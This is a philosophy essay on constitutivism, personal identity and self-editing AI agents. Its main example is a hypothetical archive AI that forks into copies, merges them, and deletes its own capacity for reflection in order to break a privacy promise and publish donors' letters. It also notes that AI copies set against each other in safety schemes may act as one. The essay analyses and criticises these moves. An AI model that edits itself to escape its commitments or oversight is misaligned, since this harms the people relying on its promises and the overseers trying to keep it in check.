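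In Hinchman's variation, you also have an important lecture to prepare, and reconsidering whether to drink would be worse for you than the illness. You can therefore reasonably expect never to reconsider. Hinchman argues that you still can't form the intention to drink, because the fact that it would be reasonable not to reconsider a decision to drink doesn't make it reasonable to follow through on it.

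A self-editing agent could install a state that would make it drink the toxin, then lock that state in place. Kavka's rules forbid external devices, such as a machine that administers the toxin, and the locked state looks more like such a device than like an intention. The lock guarantees that the agent won't reconsider, but by Hinchman's reasoning, that isn't enough to make its earlier decision a good reason for what it does at noon.

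Hinchman thinks real commitment depends on earlier and later selves trusting each other. When the human archivist decides on Sunday to phone the heirs, she trusts her later self to reconsider only with good reason. When she picks up the phone on Tuesday without deliberating again, she trusts the self who decided. She must also expect that when she looks back from Wednesday, what she did will make sense to her. Hinchman says none of this requires her Sunday and Tuesday selves to identify with a common principle. If so, people can stay unified over time with less than Korsgaard demands, and without a lock.

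Looking back without regret is not enough, though. Michael Bratman had proposed that an intention is stable if the agent expects not to regret following through on it, and to regret not doing so. Hinchman's lecture case meets this condition, but only because reconsidering would be a burden, which has nothing to do with why you meant to drink. A locked agent would also look back without regret, since it has made regret impossible, so its contentment on Wednesday would not be evidence that Sunday's decision was good.

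### Agents who need other agents

Korsgaard starts with a single agent, argues that it must share reasons with itself, and then tries to extend this sharing to everyone else. Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, thinks this makes agency social in the wrong way. He calls her view "inside-out" because it starts with an agent's relation to itself, which the agent can then extend to any other people it meets.

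His worry is that other people then matter only indirectly. Suppose someone promises herself to smile at strangers more. If she scowls at a passer-by, she breaks her promise but doesn't wrong the passer-by, except perhaps by being rude, because she doesn't owe the promise to strangers. Samuel cites a similar objection from Tarasenko-Struc, who argues that on Korsgaard's view others can obligate us only because we grant them the authority to. Even if Korsgaard's argument worked, the archive agent might owe it only to itself to treat the donors well, and the family would probably think the agent had misunderstood why it should.

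Samuel's alternative is "outside-in" and draws on the German philosophers Johann Gottlieb Fichte and G. W. F. Hegel, for whom being an agent requires mutual recognition with actual other people. For Fichte, we become agents by responding to another's summons, a call that treats us as free to answer. Some other recent accounts also treat relations to other people as part of agency from the start. Walden thinks a person's agency depends on others' being able to interpret her, which gives them a kind of authority she has to respect. Bachman (2018), in *Shared Agency in the Kingdom of Ends*, takes the moral law to be constitutive of shared agency.

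An account like Samuel's could help a good deal with the triviality objection, which assumes that a self-editing agent can meet the standard of agency by changing itself. The agent can delete its pity or lock in its ambitions, but it can't give itself other people's recognition by editing its own files. If the recognition also has to be mutual, a tyrant can't get it from people whose standing he denies, however well organised he is internally.

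But some agents seem to stay one agent over time without anyone else. *The Politics of the Self* describes imaginary creatures called Anchorites, who live alone and far apart on a large planet, and who neither cooperate nor want to. Suppose an Anchorite feels like eating its winter stores in autumn, but decides against it and sticks to a plan. It has never recognised anyone or been recognised, and it's hard to see what it lacks as an agent. Samuel could say that an Anchorite only resembles an agent, but someone could then ask why resembling one isn't enough.

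Agents can also limit recognition to their own group. Landowners in the Russia of Parfit's story could recognise one another as free agents and keep their word to one another, while treating the peasants as part of the estate. If recognition by some agents is enough for agency, a tyrant can be an agent as long as a few friends recognise him. If agency requires recognition among all agents, Samuel needs an argument for that, much as Korsgaard needed one to get from sharing reasons with her later self to sharing them with everyone else.

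Samuel acknowledges that trying to derive particular moral requirements from mutual recognition raises many of Korsgaard's difficulties again. He thinks it more promising to look at how recognition develops into actual forms of social life. The archive agent would then learn what it owes the donors partly from the practice of entrusting papers to an archive, and not just by examining its own will. But serfdom was also an actual form of social life, so the account needs a way to distinguish practices that embody recognition from those that only appear to do so to the people they favour.

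## What happens to unity when an agent copies itself or merges with another?

Arguments about what an agent owes to others assume that we can tell where one agent stops and the next begins. This is easy with human beings, because each has a separate body. It is harder with a program that can fork into two or more running copies or merge with another program.

In her 1989 reply to Parfit, Korsgaard argues that the need to act with a single body is a large part of what makes you one agent at any given moment. When surgeons have cut the nerves connecting the two halves of a patient's brain, each half seems in some experiments to be unaware of what the other is doing. One patient tried to hug his wife with one arm and fend her off with the other. Korsgaard asks you to imagine that the halves of your own brain disagree and that each sends its own orders to your limbs. Neither half would get anything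 done until they agreed, because they share one body.

### One life, several bodies

Korsgaard accepts that the basic unit of agency might be different if our technology were different. Thomas Nagel imagined a society in which everyone over thirty enters a machine once a year. The machine destroys the person's body and builds a new one, with the same memories and character, that has not aged. Korsgaard says one of these "series-persons" would be a person, since it could carry out long plans and keep up its relationships with others. In an example from Bernard Williams, many copies of someone exist at the same time. Korsgaard says the copies together are not a person, because they "would not necessarily lead a common life".

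This leaves room for copies that do lead a common life. Korsgaard says that agents come in different sizes, and that a group that needs to act as a unit can form itself into a state or a corporation. Even two people who can communicate may become a single agent for one activity, such as carrying a piano downstairs.

Suppose the archive agent makes ten copies of itself to catalogue a large collection. Each copy takes a tenth of the boxes, and they all write to the same catalogue. When two of them disagree about how to describe a letter, they follow a rule all ten accept. Korsgaard could count the ten as one agent. Each copy can regard the whole catalogue as its own work, including entries it would have worded differently.

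Suppose the copies work for a year without comparing notes. One deals mostly with donors' families and becomes very protective of their privacy, while another deals mostly with historians and becomes impatient with restrictions. Each revises its own rules for reasons that seem good to it. They still have the same name and old memories, but they no longer have a shared way to settle disagreements. If the historians' copy learns that the families' copy has closed a box, it might think "we closed it", or it might start looking for another set of scans. The more often it looks for other scans, the less sense it makes to call the copies one agent.

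There may be no particular day on which the copies become two agents. Korsgaard can accept this, because people who work together are also one agent for some purposes and several for others. The copies could also delay the separation by combining their memories every night. Parfit describes imaginary people who fuse every autumn and divide every spring. Each lives for only half a year, so "I" would cover too little time to be as useful to them as it is to us. They would mostly talk about their past and future selves instead.

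### Does an earlier promise bind both copies?

Parfit also imagines that a surgeon divides his brain and transplants the halves into the bodies of his two brothers. Both people wake up with his memories and character. They are two different people, so they can't both be him, and nothing favours one over the other. Parfit concludes that he is best described as neither of them. But he doesn't think uniqueness matters much, so he regards division as about as good as ordinary survival. He compares someone who regards division as death to someone who refuses a drug that would double his remaining years because he thinks taking it would kill him.

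Suppose the archive agent promises to keep a family's letters closed for twenty years, and an hour later it splits into two copies. If a promise binds only the agent that made it, and neither copy is that agent, then the promise binds nobody, and an agent could escape any promise by copying itself.

Parfit can avoid this result. On his view, commitments weaken as psychological connections weaken, and at one o'clock each copy is as strongly connected to the agent before the fork as the agent would have been without forking. But he also thinks someone could reasonably hold that past commitments never bind anyone if personal identity involves no deep fact. Korsgaard's idea that people author the changes they choose gives no reason to favour one copy, since both come from the agent's own decision to fork.

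Parfit raises a further difficulty by suggesting that a promise binds only the self who makes it, even though someone can promise to help another person and all her later selves. *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) suggests an answer. It defends the view that each agent lasts only a short time, and notes that we hold people responsible in several ways, including for complicity and through liability. Someone may therefore be responsible for a past act without being the agent who did it. If so, the copies could inherit the promise, much as companies formed when a larger one breaks up can inherit its debts.

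Each copy's duties depend on the promise. If the agent promised to keep the letters closed, both copies must do so, since either could break the promise alone. If it promised to phone the heirs, one call is enough, though each copy should make sure that somebody makes it. If it promised to spend half its time on the family's papers, it is hard to say whether the family can now expect half of one copy's time or half of each copy's.

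Promises made *to* the agent raise a similar question. If the family promised not to show the letters to any other archive, one copy might be willing to release the family from the promise while the other wanted it kept. Presumably both copies would have to agree to the release, but the original promise doesn't settle this.

### The fork that removes a conflict

Parfit thinks that division could sometimes be better than ordinary survival. If he wanted to be both a novelist and a philosopher, he could divide, and each resulting person could follow one career and take pride in the other's success. Division would help less if he were torn between an unpleasant duty and a seductive desire. Both resulting people would inherit the conflict, and neither would see why he should be the one to do the duty.

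A self-editing agent could get around this. The archive agent wants both to publish the family's letters and to protect the family's privacy. Suppose it has made no promise about the letters, and it forks into Publisher, a copy that cares only about publication, and Keeper, a copy that cares only about privacy. Each copy identifies with a principle that nothing in it resists. Both are more unified than the agent they came from, but nobody has decided what to do with the letters.

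What happens next depends on who controls the scans. If both copies have them, Publisher can put them online, and Keeper then has nothing left to protect. One agent can publish alone, while secrecy needs everyone's cooperation, so the fork favors publication even though it seemed to treat the two values equally. If the letters can go online only when both copies agree, Keeper can just as easily keep them secret by never agreeing.

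Whether this is a failure of unity depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. If each copy is an agent, there are two well-unified agents that disagree, as separate agents often do. If the pair is an agent, it is more divided than before, because the original agent could consider both values together and now neither copy does. We can know everything about what the copies value and do without knowing which description to use. So we can't use the standard of unity to judge whether the fork was an improvement until we have decided on other grounds where the agent ends. This strengthens the triviality objection, since an agent can meet the standard by changing how many agents there are as well as by changing what it values.

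Korsgaard could reply that the fork was itself an action, and a bad one, because the original agent had to decide about the letters and avoided the decision. A parliament that can't agree on a budget doesn't solve the problem by splitting into two parliaments that each pass a budget for the same country. This is a fair criticism of the original agent, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong with Publisher or Keeper now.

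A better reply starts from her claim that people who live on the same territory have an "imperative need" to form a state. The copies share a box of letters, much as the halves of a brain share a body. As long as they share it, they need a common way to decide what to do with it, even if they no longer think of themselves as one agent. This also explains why Parfit's novelist and philosopher could divide happily, since they mostly need different things.

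But agents can need a common procedure without being parts of one badly constituted agent. Two countries that depend on the same river need a treaty, but each can be well governed without one. An agent that expects to win may not even need a common procedure. Publisher, for example, has nothing to negotiate about once it has the scans.

A human being with two conflicting values can't give each its own body, so she has to find some way of living with both. Korsgaard says that mere technological possibilities don't affect the necessity of acting and living. She is right that Publisher and Keeper still have to act, but they no longer have to act together. Much of the pressure on a person to reconcile her values comes from having to act as a single agent.

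### Where does an agent end?

Carol Rovane, an American philosopher, thinks that agents draw their own boundaries. In *The Bounds of Agency*, Rovane (1997) argued that many human beings could make up one person and that one human being could contain several. Rovane (2017), in *Is group agency a social phenomenon?*, explains that an agent is nothing more than a set of thoughts and other mental episodes that fall together under a commitment to rational unity. This commitment includes several requirements:

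- Consistency: the agent should resolve conflicts among its beliefs.
- Closure: it should accept what its attitudes imply.
- Transitivity: if it ranks A above B and B above C, it should rank A above C.

An agent that meets these requirements can judge what it would be best to do, all things considered. It may often fall short and still have the commitment, as long as it treats its failures as reasons to criticise itself.

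Rovane holds that this kind of unity always takes effort and that no biological fact determines where it must occur. People can achieve it within a whole human life, within part of one, or across a group. She thinks that when a group achieves it, the members usually become somewhat less unified themselves. When a manager decides something from her company's point of view, the decision belongs to the company, and the rest of the manager's thoughts may form an agent slightly smaller than a human being. Rovane thinks Jean-Jacques Rousseau's ideal political community may be an exception. It exists only to protect its citizens' liberty and well-being, so they might identify with its will completely.

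On this account, Publisher and Keeper are two agents if each is committed only to the unity of its own thoughts. Rovane also says that an agent can rationally ignore other agents' commitments unless its own commitments require it to consider them, though ignoring them might be a moral failing. So before the fork, it would have been irrational for the archive agent to publish the letters without considering privacy, but after the fork, Publisher can do so rationally.

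Rovane can accept this because she separates rational requirements from moral ones. Korsgaard has more difficulty accepting it, because she needs her argument for public reasons to show that Publisher must still take Keeper's reasons into account.

An agent might still have good reasons to remain one agent. According to Metapsychology's review of *The Bounds of Agency* (1997), Rovane distinguishes persons by their commitments to unifying projects. If the archive agent wants to run an archive that both donors and historians trust, it has a reason to keep both values under one commitment. But a self-editing agent could delete that project, so its boundary would depend on values it could change.

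Copies that want to act as one agent also need a way to combine their judgments, and simple majority voting can fail. Christian List and Philip Pettit study this problem in their work on groups as agents. Suppose three copies of the archive agent agree to publish a letter if the person it names is dead and the donor has consented, and otherwise to keep it closed. The copies then vote on each question.

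| Copy | Is the person dead? | Has the donor consented? | Should we publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each copy's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. In separate votes, the copies decide that each of the two conditions for publishing is met and also that they shouldn't publish.

Rovane reports that List and Pettit respond to such failures by proposing limits on how a group combines its members' views, rather than concluding that groups can't be rational. For instance, the copies could vote only on the two conditions and accept whatever follows, which would mean publishing. Or they could vote only on whether to publish, and the letter would stay closed. Both procedures avoid the inconsistency, so the copies can't choose between them just by trying to be consistent.

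### Which AI system is the agent?

Researchers face a practical version of this question with existing AI systems. Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* takes its name from a grove of aspens in Utah, where about 47,000 genetically identical trees grow from a single root system. If you cut down one tree, the rest stay standing, but the whole grove is in another sense one organism. Kulveit thinks that the individuality of AI systems is often at least as strange. When someone asks whether an AI wants to preserve its goals, "the AI" might mean any of these:

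- a single conversation;
- the trained model behind all of its conversations;
- a family of models that keeps roughly the same name and character through updates;
- a character, which developers could probably recreate by training a different model;
- a loose collective of similar models that tend to behave alike.

If the archive agent is a single conversation, it may fork whenever someone opens a second window. If it is the trained model, and both Publisher and Keeper run on that model, they may be one badly divided agent.

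The choice also affects predictions. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making your hands fight a duel. Staging a fight is easy, but having a real one is hard, because whatever controls each hand knows too much about what the other will do. Many AI safety proposals rely on setting AI systems against each other. An analysis that treats two copies of a model as opponents could go badly wrong if the copies behave more like one person's two hands.

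According to Yoshizawa and Kanai, two exact copies begin as the same functional self and become different selves as their experiences diverge. Publisher and Keeper would be different selves immediately, because their goals differ. Yoshizawa and Kanai also cite a 2026 study by Douglas and colleagues, which found that how people frame an AI system's identity can influence its behaviour. An edit may therefore also be able to change where an agent draws the line between itself and others.

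Courts have to decide what counts as one agent even while philosophers disagree. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that when an AI causes harm, courts first have to establish which AI did it. They add that even today a "single" agent is often an ensemble of instances based on several models. One option is to draw the boundary using external facts. Perrier notes that ordinary software gets its identity over time this way, through version control, deployment systems and institutional records. A court could likewise treat Publisher and Keeper as one system because the same archive runs both. That might be a sensible way to decide who pays for the damage, but it wouldn't give Publisher any reason of its own to care about privacy.

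### Merging two agents

Parfit imagines a world in which people fuse naturally. Compatible traits survive, so someone who plans to visit Venice and someone who plans to visit Padua become one person who plans to visit both. Incompatible traits of equal strength cancel out. If a socialist who loves Wagner fuses with a conservative who hates him, the result is "a tone-deaf floating voter". If Publisher and Keeper merged like this, the new agent might have no conflict about the letters because it no longer cared what happened to them.

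To keep both values, the merged agent needs a way to trade one off against the other. Suppose it has three options, each scored by Publisher's standards and by Keeper's.

| Option | Publisher | Keeper |
|---|---|---|
| x: publish everything | 10 | 0 |
| y: publish with the names removed | 6 | 6 |
| z: keep the letters closed | 0 | 10 |

The merged agent gives Publisher's values a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and Keeper's a weight of 1 − w. It then picks the option with the highest weighted sum. Option x scores 10w, y always scores 6, and z scores 10(1 − w). The agent therefore chooses

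- z if w is below 0.4;
- y if w is between 0.4 and 0.6;
- x if w is above 0.6.

(At exactly 0.4 or 0.6, two options tie.) Whatever the weight, the agent ranks its options consistently and can act on the ranking wholeheartedly. Coherence therefore doesn't determine the weight, although the weight determines what happens to the letters. After forking and merging, the archive agent faces its original problem again: how to rank its two values.

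The economist John Harsanyi proved that if the parties and the merged agent all maximise expected utility, share the same beliefs, and the merged agent respects any preference the parties have in common, it must maximise some weighted sum of their utilities. His theorem doesn't determine the weights.

Equal weights are arbitrary here because the two sets of numbers have no common scale. If we double all of Publisher's numbers, to 20, 12 and 0, its preferences stay the same. But with equal weights, x now scores 10, y 9 and z 5, so the merged agent publishes everything. To give the two sides equal weight in any meaningful sense, we would first have to compare how much the letters matter to each, and we can't do that just from knowing that each side is coherent.

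Fixed weights can also be a mistake when the parties have different beliefs, as Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They could split it evenly, or they could agree that Alice gets all of it if it looks red and Bob gets all of it if it looks green. Under this second agreement, each of them expects

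0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

which is better than the 20 that each would get from an even split. Any robot that gave their interests fixed weights would do worse by at least one of them.

Critch considers policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other. He proves that a machine following such a policy must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and must shift weight towards the party whose beliefs better predict what it observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's interests then count nine times as much as Bob's.

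This gives the merged archive agent a peculiar way of changing its values. If Publisher had expected most families to be pleased to see their letters in print, Keeper had expected complaints, and the families turn out to be pleased, it makes some sense for the merged agent to worry less about privacy. But Critch's rule would also shift the weights toward Publisher if the two had disagreed about the weather and Keeper had been wrong, and the agent would again care less about privacy.

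Critch remarks that this kind of updating might feel to the agent like finding the answer to a moral question. An agent of the kind Korsgaard describes could step back and ask whether rain is any reason to care less about privacy. It would probably decide that it isn't, and might then restore the old weights. But if Publisher and Keeper had expected the merged agent to do this, they would have had less reason to accept the bargain.

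Pareto optimality doesn't settle the starting weights either. As Critch points out, a machine that served one party and ignored the other would also be Pareto optimal. The parties would have to bargain, and each would compare any offer with what it could get without merging. If each thought it had an even chance of getting its way by holding out, holding out would be worth 5 to each. Both would do better with y, while x would be unacceptable to Keeper and z to Publisher. But if Publisher already had the scans, it could get 10 on its own and would have no reason to accept less. The merged agent would then publish everything. It would be fully unified, but its priorities would have been determined by which party happened to have the scans.

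## Could an agent edit itself out of agency and so escape its norms?

Korsgaard's norms apply to every agent that results from a fork or a merger, because each one acts. But a self-editing agent might also be able to stop being an agent. Suppose the archive agent deletes its capacity to step back from its incentives and ask whether to act on them. It can still search the collection, write to donors and upload scans, but its strongest impulse now determines what it does. If the norms of practical reason apply only to agents, it seems to have escaped all of them with one edit.

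In 2006, David Enoch used a similar possibility to argue against every form of constitutivism. He imagined a "shmagent", a being very similar to an agent but without the feature that makes something an agent. In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009), Ferrero quotes the shmagent's answer to Korsgaard: "Perhaps I can't act without aiming at self-constitution, but why should I act?"

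Enoch argues by comparing agency to chess. The rules and the aim of checkmate determine which moves are good, but they don't determine whether a player has a reason to play. If the building is about to collapse, she should leave the board. Enoch thinks that the standards of agency likewise matter only to someone with a reason to be an agent, and that this reason would have to come from outside those standards. If so, constitutivists haven't found the ultimate source of norms.

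For human beings, escaping agency is a thought experiment, since nobody can become a shmagent and carry on with ordinary life. Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, considers the reply that shmagency doesn't matter if creatures with our psychology can't become shmagents. That reply wouldn't help with a self-editing agent, which might be able to become one.

### Asking from the inside

Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. It has a wider jurisdiction, because it covers everything a person does intentionally, including both playing chess and deciding to give it up. It is also closed under reflection. Someone can set chess aside while she considers whether to play, but considering whether to be an agent already exercises agency, because weighing reasons for action is part of being an agent. A real shmagent therefore couldn't challenge anybody, since even the right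 words would mean no more coming from it than from a trained parrot.

Enoch also suggests that someone who can't leave agency might take part under protest, without accepting its aims. Ferrero answers that people who go through the motions of a game are still acting. A person forced to play chess at gunpoint may not care about winning, but she moves the pieces on purpose, to stay alive. Likewise, someone who intentionally pretended to be an agent would already be one.

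Ferrero allows that agents can leave agency. They can take sleeping pills or kill themselves, and he mentions in a note that some might try to turn themselves into wantons, who simply act on the desire of the moment. This is more or less what the archive agent does. But it weighs reasons while deciding whether to leave, and once it has decided, it has to take the necessary steps, such as finding the right file and checking that the edit will work. It meets the standards of agency until the edit takes effect.

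Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, thinks constitutivists should stop calling agency inescapable. He compares agency to his office, which he can leave only by doing something in it, such as standing up, but which isn't a prison. He defends constitutivism by distinguishing two questions that Enoch could be asking in his challenge to it.

An agent may consider whether to stop being an agent. People do this whenever they consider taking a nap or having a general anaesthetic, and a soldier may have to do it when deciding whether to jump on a grenade. The norms of agency apply to these decisions, and sometimes they favour stopping. Suppose, for example, that the norm of agency were to get as much pleasure as possible. People who pursue pleasure too deliberately often miss it, so following the norm might require them to stop deliberating. This wouldn't undermine the norm, because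 the requirement to stop would get its authority from the norm itself.

The other question is whether something that isn't an agent has a reason to become one. Silverstein thinks the question makes no sense, because only something that can act for reasons can have reasons to act. Nobody wakes up for a reason, since a sleeper can't yet act on one. Silverstein also doesn't think it makes sense to ask what reasons squirrels have for what they do.

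Ferrero and Silverstein both doubt that a shmagent could be as much like an agent as Enoch supposes. Silverstein compares it to "shmess", a game just like chess except that it has no pieces, no board and different rules. Ferrero thinks that something indifferent to the standards of agency could look like an agent for long only in extraordinary circumstances. The archive agent's circumstances may be extraordinary enough, because it keeps the skills it acquired while it was an agent. A donor who wrote to it after the edit might get a sensible reply. This resemblance wouldn't give it reasons, but it might make it hard for anyone else to tell that it was no longer an agent.

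### Do the norms need a further reason behind them?

Paakkunainen (2018) argues in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* that it doesn't matter who can ask Enoch's question. Enoch imagines a philosopher who writes a paper arguing that nobody should write papers. She is inconsistent, but her argument might still be sound. Paakkunainen adds that a being that never acted could still be interested in philosophy and wonder whether agents have any reason to be agents.

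Her own answer is that constitutivists don't need such a reason. A hundred objects can be red because of how their surfaces reflect light, without a further red thing making them red. Similarly, the nature of agency could give agents a hundred reasons for action without a further reason to be an agent. Such a reason wouldn't help anyway. If it came from the nature of agency, constitutivists would have to explain it like any other reason, and if it came from somewhere else, their theory would be incomplete.

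If Paakkunainen is right, the archive agent could have no reason to be an agent and still have reasons to keep its promises for as long as it was one. But she acknowledges that she leaves constitutivists' main task undone, which is to explain why the standards of agency give reasons when the standards of some other activities don't. Someone could invent a game of stealing food from children, with its own standards of good play, but those standards would give nobody a reason to steal.

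She sketches one way to do this. Suppose that an agent who deliberated well by the standards of agency would give the right weight to everything we independently think matters. The best explanation might be that a reason is whatever such an agent would take into account. This strategy would require a demanding standard of agency. If a tyrant can meet Korsgaard's narrow standard by governing himself with a universal law, as the triviality objection suggests, then that standard doesn't match our judgments about reasons very well.

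### Thin agents, alienated agents and Martians

Evan Tiffany accepts that nobody can challenge agency from outside it, but thinks constitutivists use "agency" in two senses. According to Leffler, Tiffany argues that the agency nobody can opt out of is too minimal to support strong norms. It may require only the ability to act for reasons. Kantians such as Korsgaard use a richer kind to get those norms, one that includes a commitment to the categorical imperative.

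Leffler thinks this begs the question against Korsgaard, who claims that there is only one relevant kind of agency and that it includes the richer commitments. If she is right, nobody can keep the minimal kind and drop the rest. A self-editing agent could try, by deleting whatever seemed to hold it to the categorical imperative and keeping its ability to weigh reasons. But even if it still behaved sensibly, that wouldn't settle the dispute, because Tiffany could say that it had got rid of the richer kind, and Korsgaard could say either that the commitment was still there or that the agent was no longer really weighing reasons.

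Michael Bukoski raises a different objection, against David Velleman's constitutivism. Velleman holds that every action aims partly at self-understanding, so agents tend to do what makes sense to them given their picture of themselves. He also argues that the aim supports itself, because having it makes an agent easier to understand. Bukoski replies that in some agents the aim would undermine itself. Someone who sees herself as a thoroughgoing utilitarian cares about everyone's welfare, so it would make most sense for her to value self-understanding only when it is useful. She would be alienated from the aim that gives her reasons, much as an unwilling addict is alienated from his craving. Velleman wants an agent's reasons to depend on her own motives, but many philosophers who agree with him on this deny that motives a person rejects give her reasons.

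A self-editing agent in her position could go further and delete the aim, and the aim might give it a reason to do so. Bukoski's argument doesn't apply directly to Korsgaard, since Korsgaard's standard isn't a motive that an agent finds in itself. But she thinks an incentive gives an agent a reason only if the agent can endorse it on reflection. An agent that reflected carefully and couldn't endorse being an agent would therefore be awkward for her view too.

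Leffler tries to show that some beings can have reasons without being agents. He imagines Martians who are intelligent, well informed and moved by ordinary beliefs and desires. A Martian weighs facts that seem to favour different options and reaches a conclusion about what to do. Its psychology involves no maxims or tests of universality, so on Korsgaard's view it isn't an agent. But it seems to have reasons, and it can ask whether to become an agent. If it does have reasons, Silverstein's claim that only agents are "in the market for reasons" is false. Leffler adds that we should want one explanation for all reasons of this kind, so a theory that can't explain the Martians' reasons is probably wrong about ours.

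The Martians may be agents after all, though. They treat facts as favouring certain options, which seems to commit them to treating similar facts alike, even if they never think about it. If so, they already will universally in the minimal sense that Korsgaard's narrow standard requires. Leffler could still say that this requirement is too weak to explain why reasons have the force they do.

The archive agent therefore has two possible ways to escape its norms. It could turn itself into a wanton, which would leave nothing that deliberates. Or it could turn itself into something like a Martian, which would still weigh reasons and would probably still be subject to the minimal norms. The second change would free it only from the richer norms, and only if Korsgaard is wrong that these come with agency.

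### Leaving is something an agent does

Suppose the archive agent has promised to keep a family's letters closed for twenty years, but in the third year it wants to publish them. It knows that if it deletes its capacity to reflect, its wish to publish will take over within minutes, so it deletes that capacity in order to get the letters published.

The edit is an act, and the agent chose it as a means of getting the letters published. Any norm of agency that forbids publishing them also forbids the edit. A man who lets a dog loose so that it will bite his neighbour is responsible for the bite, even though the dog did it.

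The norms of agency apply to an agent's decision to give up its agency, so it can't avoid them by doing so just before it acts. This differs from repealing the privacy rule at 11:59 in order to publish at noon, which on Cohen's view breaks no rule, because the agent wrote the privacy rule and can delete it, but it didn't write the norms of agency and can't delete them.

Other reasons for leaving might be good. The agent could first hand the letters to another archive that would keep the promise. Or it could suspend its ability to reason for an hour because a blackmailer was about to threaten it. Threats work only on something that can respond to them. Ferrero calls such cases "rational irrationality" and finds nothing paradoxical in them.

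A verdict against leaving can guide the archive agent even though the agent that deserves the blame will be gone, because the verdict applies while the agent is deciding and can still refrain. Similarly, someone who plans a murder and expects to die in the attempt will never be punished or feel remorse, but she has just as much reason not to do it. Leaving also removes the chance to make amends, which gives the agent a further reason to be careful.

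How much this constrains the agent depends on what the norms require. The rule of taking the means to one's ends requires only that the agent choose an effective way to leave. The narrow categorical imperative might also rule out leaving to escape a promise, for the same reason that it rules out false promises. But an agent whose law covered only its own conduct could pass that test, since it can leave for good only once. An agent that had promised nothing and was tired of reflecting could leave without breaking either rule. To condemn it, Korsgaard would need the moral law, or some argument that the agent must count other people's reasons.

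An agent may also exit agency without deciding to. If an impulse triggers the deletion before the agent has considered it, no norm of agency could have guided the agent at that moment. The agent may still have been careless earlier, like a driver who falls asleep at the wheel after setting off without having slept. It is careless in this way if it knows it has strong impulses and leaves its capacity for reflection in a file that any of them can change.

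Ferrero describes one way of leaving agency that no agent could carry out as reason required. If an agent discovered that it had no reason whatsoever to be an agent, it should stop responding to reasons immediately, but any step it took to stop would be another response to a reason. Ferrero calls this "one intentional action too many." A self-editing agent might delete itself in a thousandth of a second, but the deletion would still be an action. Ferrero suspects from this paradox that there is something odd about asking agents to justify being agents at all.

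### After the exit

Once the archive agent has become a wanton, the norms of agency no longer apply to it. When the program uploads the letters, it doesn't break a promise or act on a bad principle, because it doesn't act in the relevant sense, and telling it to reconsider would be pointless. Silverstein compares those who have left agency to expatriates, who are outside their country's law while abroad and come under it again if they return. If someone restored the agent's capacity to reflect, it would again have to decide what to do about the letters, including how to make up for having published them.

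The agent does escape its norms this way, but the escape is limited. It hasn't gained permission to publish, because no agent remains for a permission to apply to. Nor have anybody else's reasons changed. Although the family can no longer argue with the program, they can still ask the archive to shut it down, and the archive may still owe them an apology.

If the agent has become something like a Martian, the family may be able to argue with it. It would consider what they told it and might change its mind, though Korsgaard's narrow standard doesn't guarantee that it would give their distress any weight.

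### Leaving in part

An agent would more likely give up its agency on only some subjects. Suppose the archive agent edits itself so that it can no longer consider privacy. A simple routine now publishes the contents of every box that arrives, while the agent deliberates as before about cataloguing, repairs and money. It is still an agent, but it no longer deliberates about what to publish.

People do something similar when they form habits or delegate decisions. A recovering alcoholic may resolve never to reconsider whether to have a drink, but she can usually notice if the rule has become harmful, for instance if a medicine she needs contains alcohol. As long as the archive agent can also ask whether to keep its publishing routine, it controls the routine and is as responsible for what the routine does as an employer is for what a clerk does on her instructions.

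An edit that also leaves the agent unable to think about this question is a harder case. Silverstein denies that anything can have a reason to do what it can't reason its way to doing. If we apply this to each subject separately, an agent that can't think about privacy has no reason to protect it. An agent could then edit away its reasons one subject at a time while remaining an agent.

But Silverstein is discussing beings that can't reason about action at all, so he needn't accept this. He could say that reasons about privacy apply to anything with a general capacity to act for reasons, even if it has blocked one use of that capacity. After all, people who have taught themselves not to notice beggars still seem to have reasons to help them. But such people could learn to notice again. If the agent can't undo its edit or even understand a complaint about it, reasons about privacy can no longer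 guide it, and we can most clearly criticize its earlier decision to make the edit.

Korsgaard's comparison of an agent to a city suggests another way to look at the case. A city can let a harbour board run its port, and the board's decisions count as the city's because the city gave the board its authority and can take it back. If the city gives up the port for good, what happens there is no longer the city's doing, although the city did decide to give it up. Likewise, the archive agent that permanently gives up control over privacy has become a smaller agent attached to a machine that publishes letters, though that smaller agent may be perfectly unified.

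This leaves it unclear how much of itself an agent has to keep. Leffler raises a similar problem for theories on which we ought to be agents because agency is valuable. Even if a perfectly sharp knife is the ideal knife, nobody needs one to cut bread. Likewise, someone might think it enough to be a fairly good agent, and a defender of such a theory would have to explain why it isn't. This question is a practical one for an agent that can give up its capacities one at a time.

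Having to decide to leave also protects an agent less if it leaves in stages. Suppose the agent first makes itself unable to consider privacy, then the feelings of donors, then the interests of anyone outside the archive. It makes each decision as an agent, and the norms apply each time, but it has fewer considerations to judge by. By the time it asks whether to give up reflection altogether, it may be able to consider only whether reflection slows down the cataloguing. The norms would still have authority over that last decision, but the agent could no longer understand most of the reasons against it.
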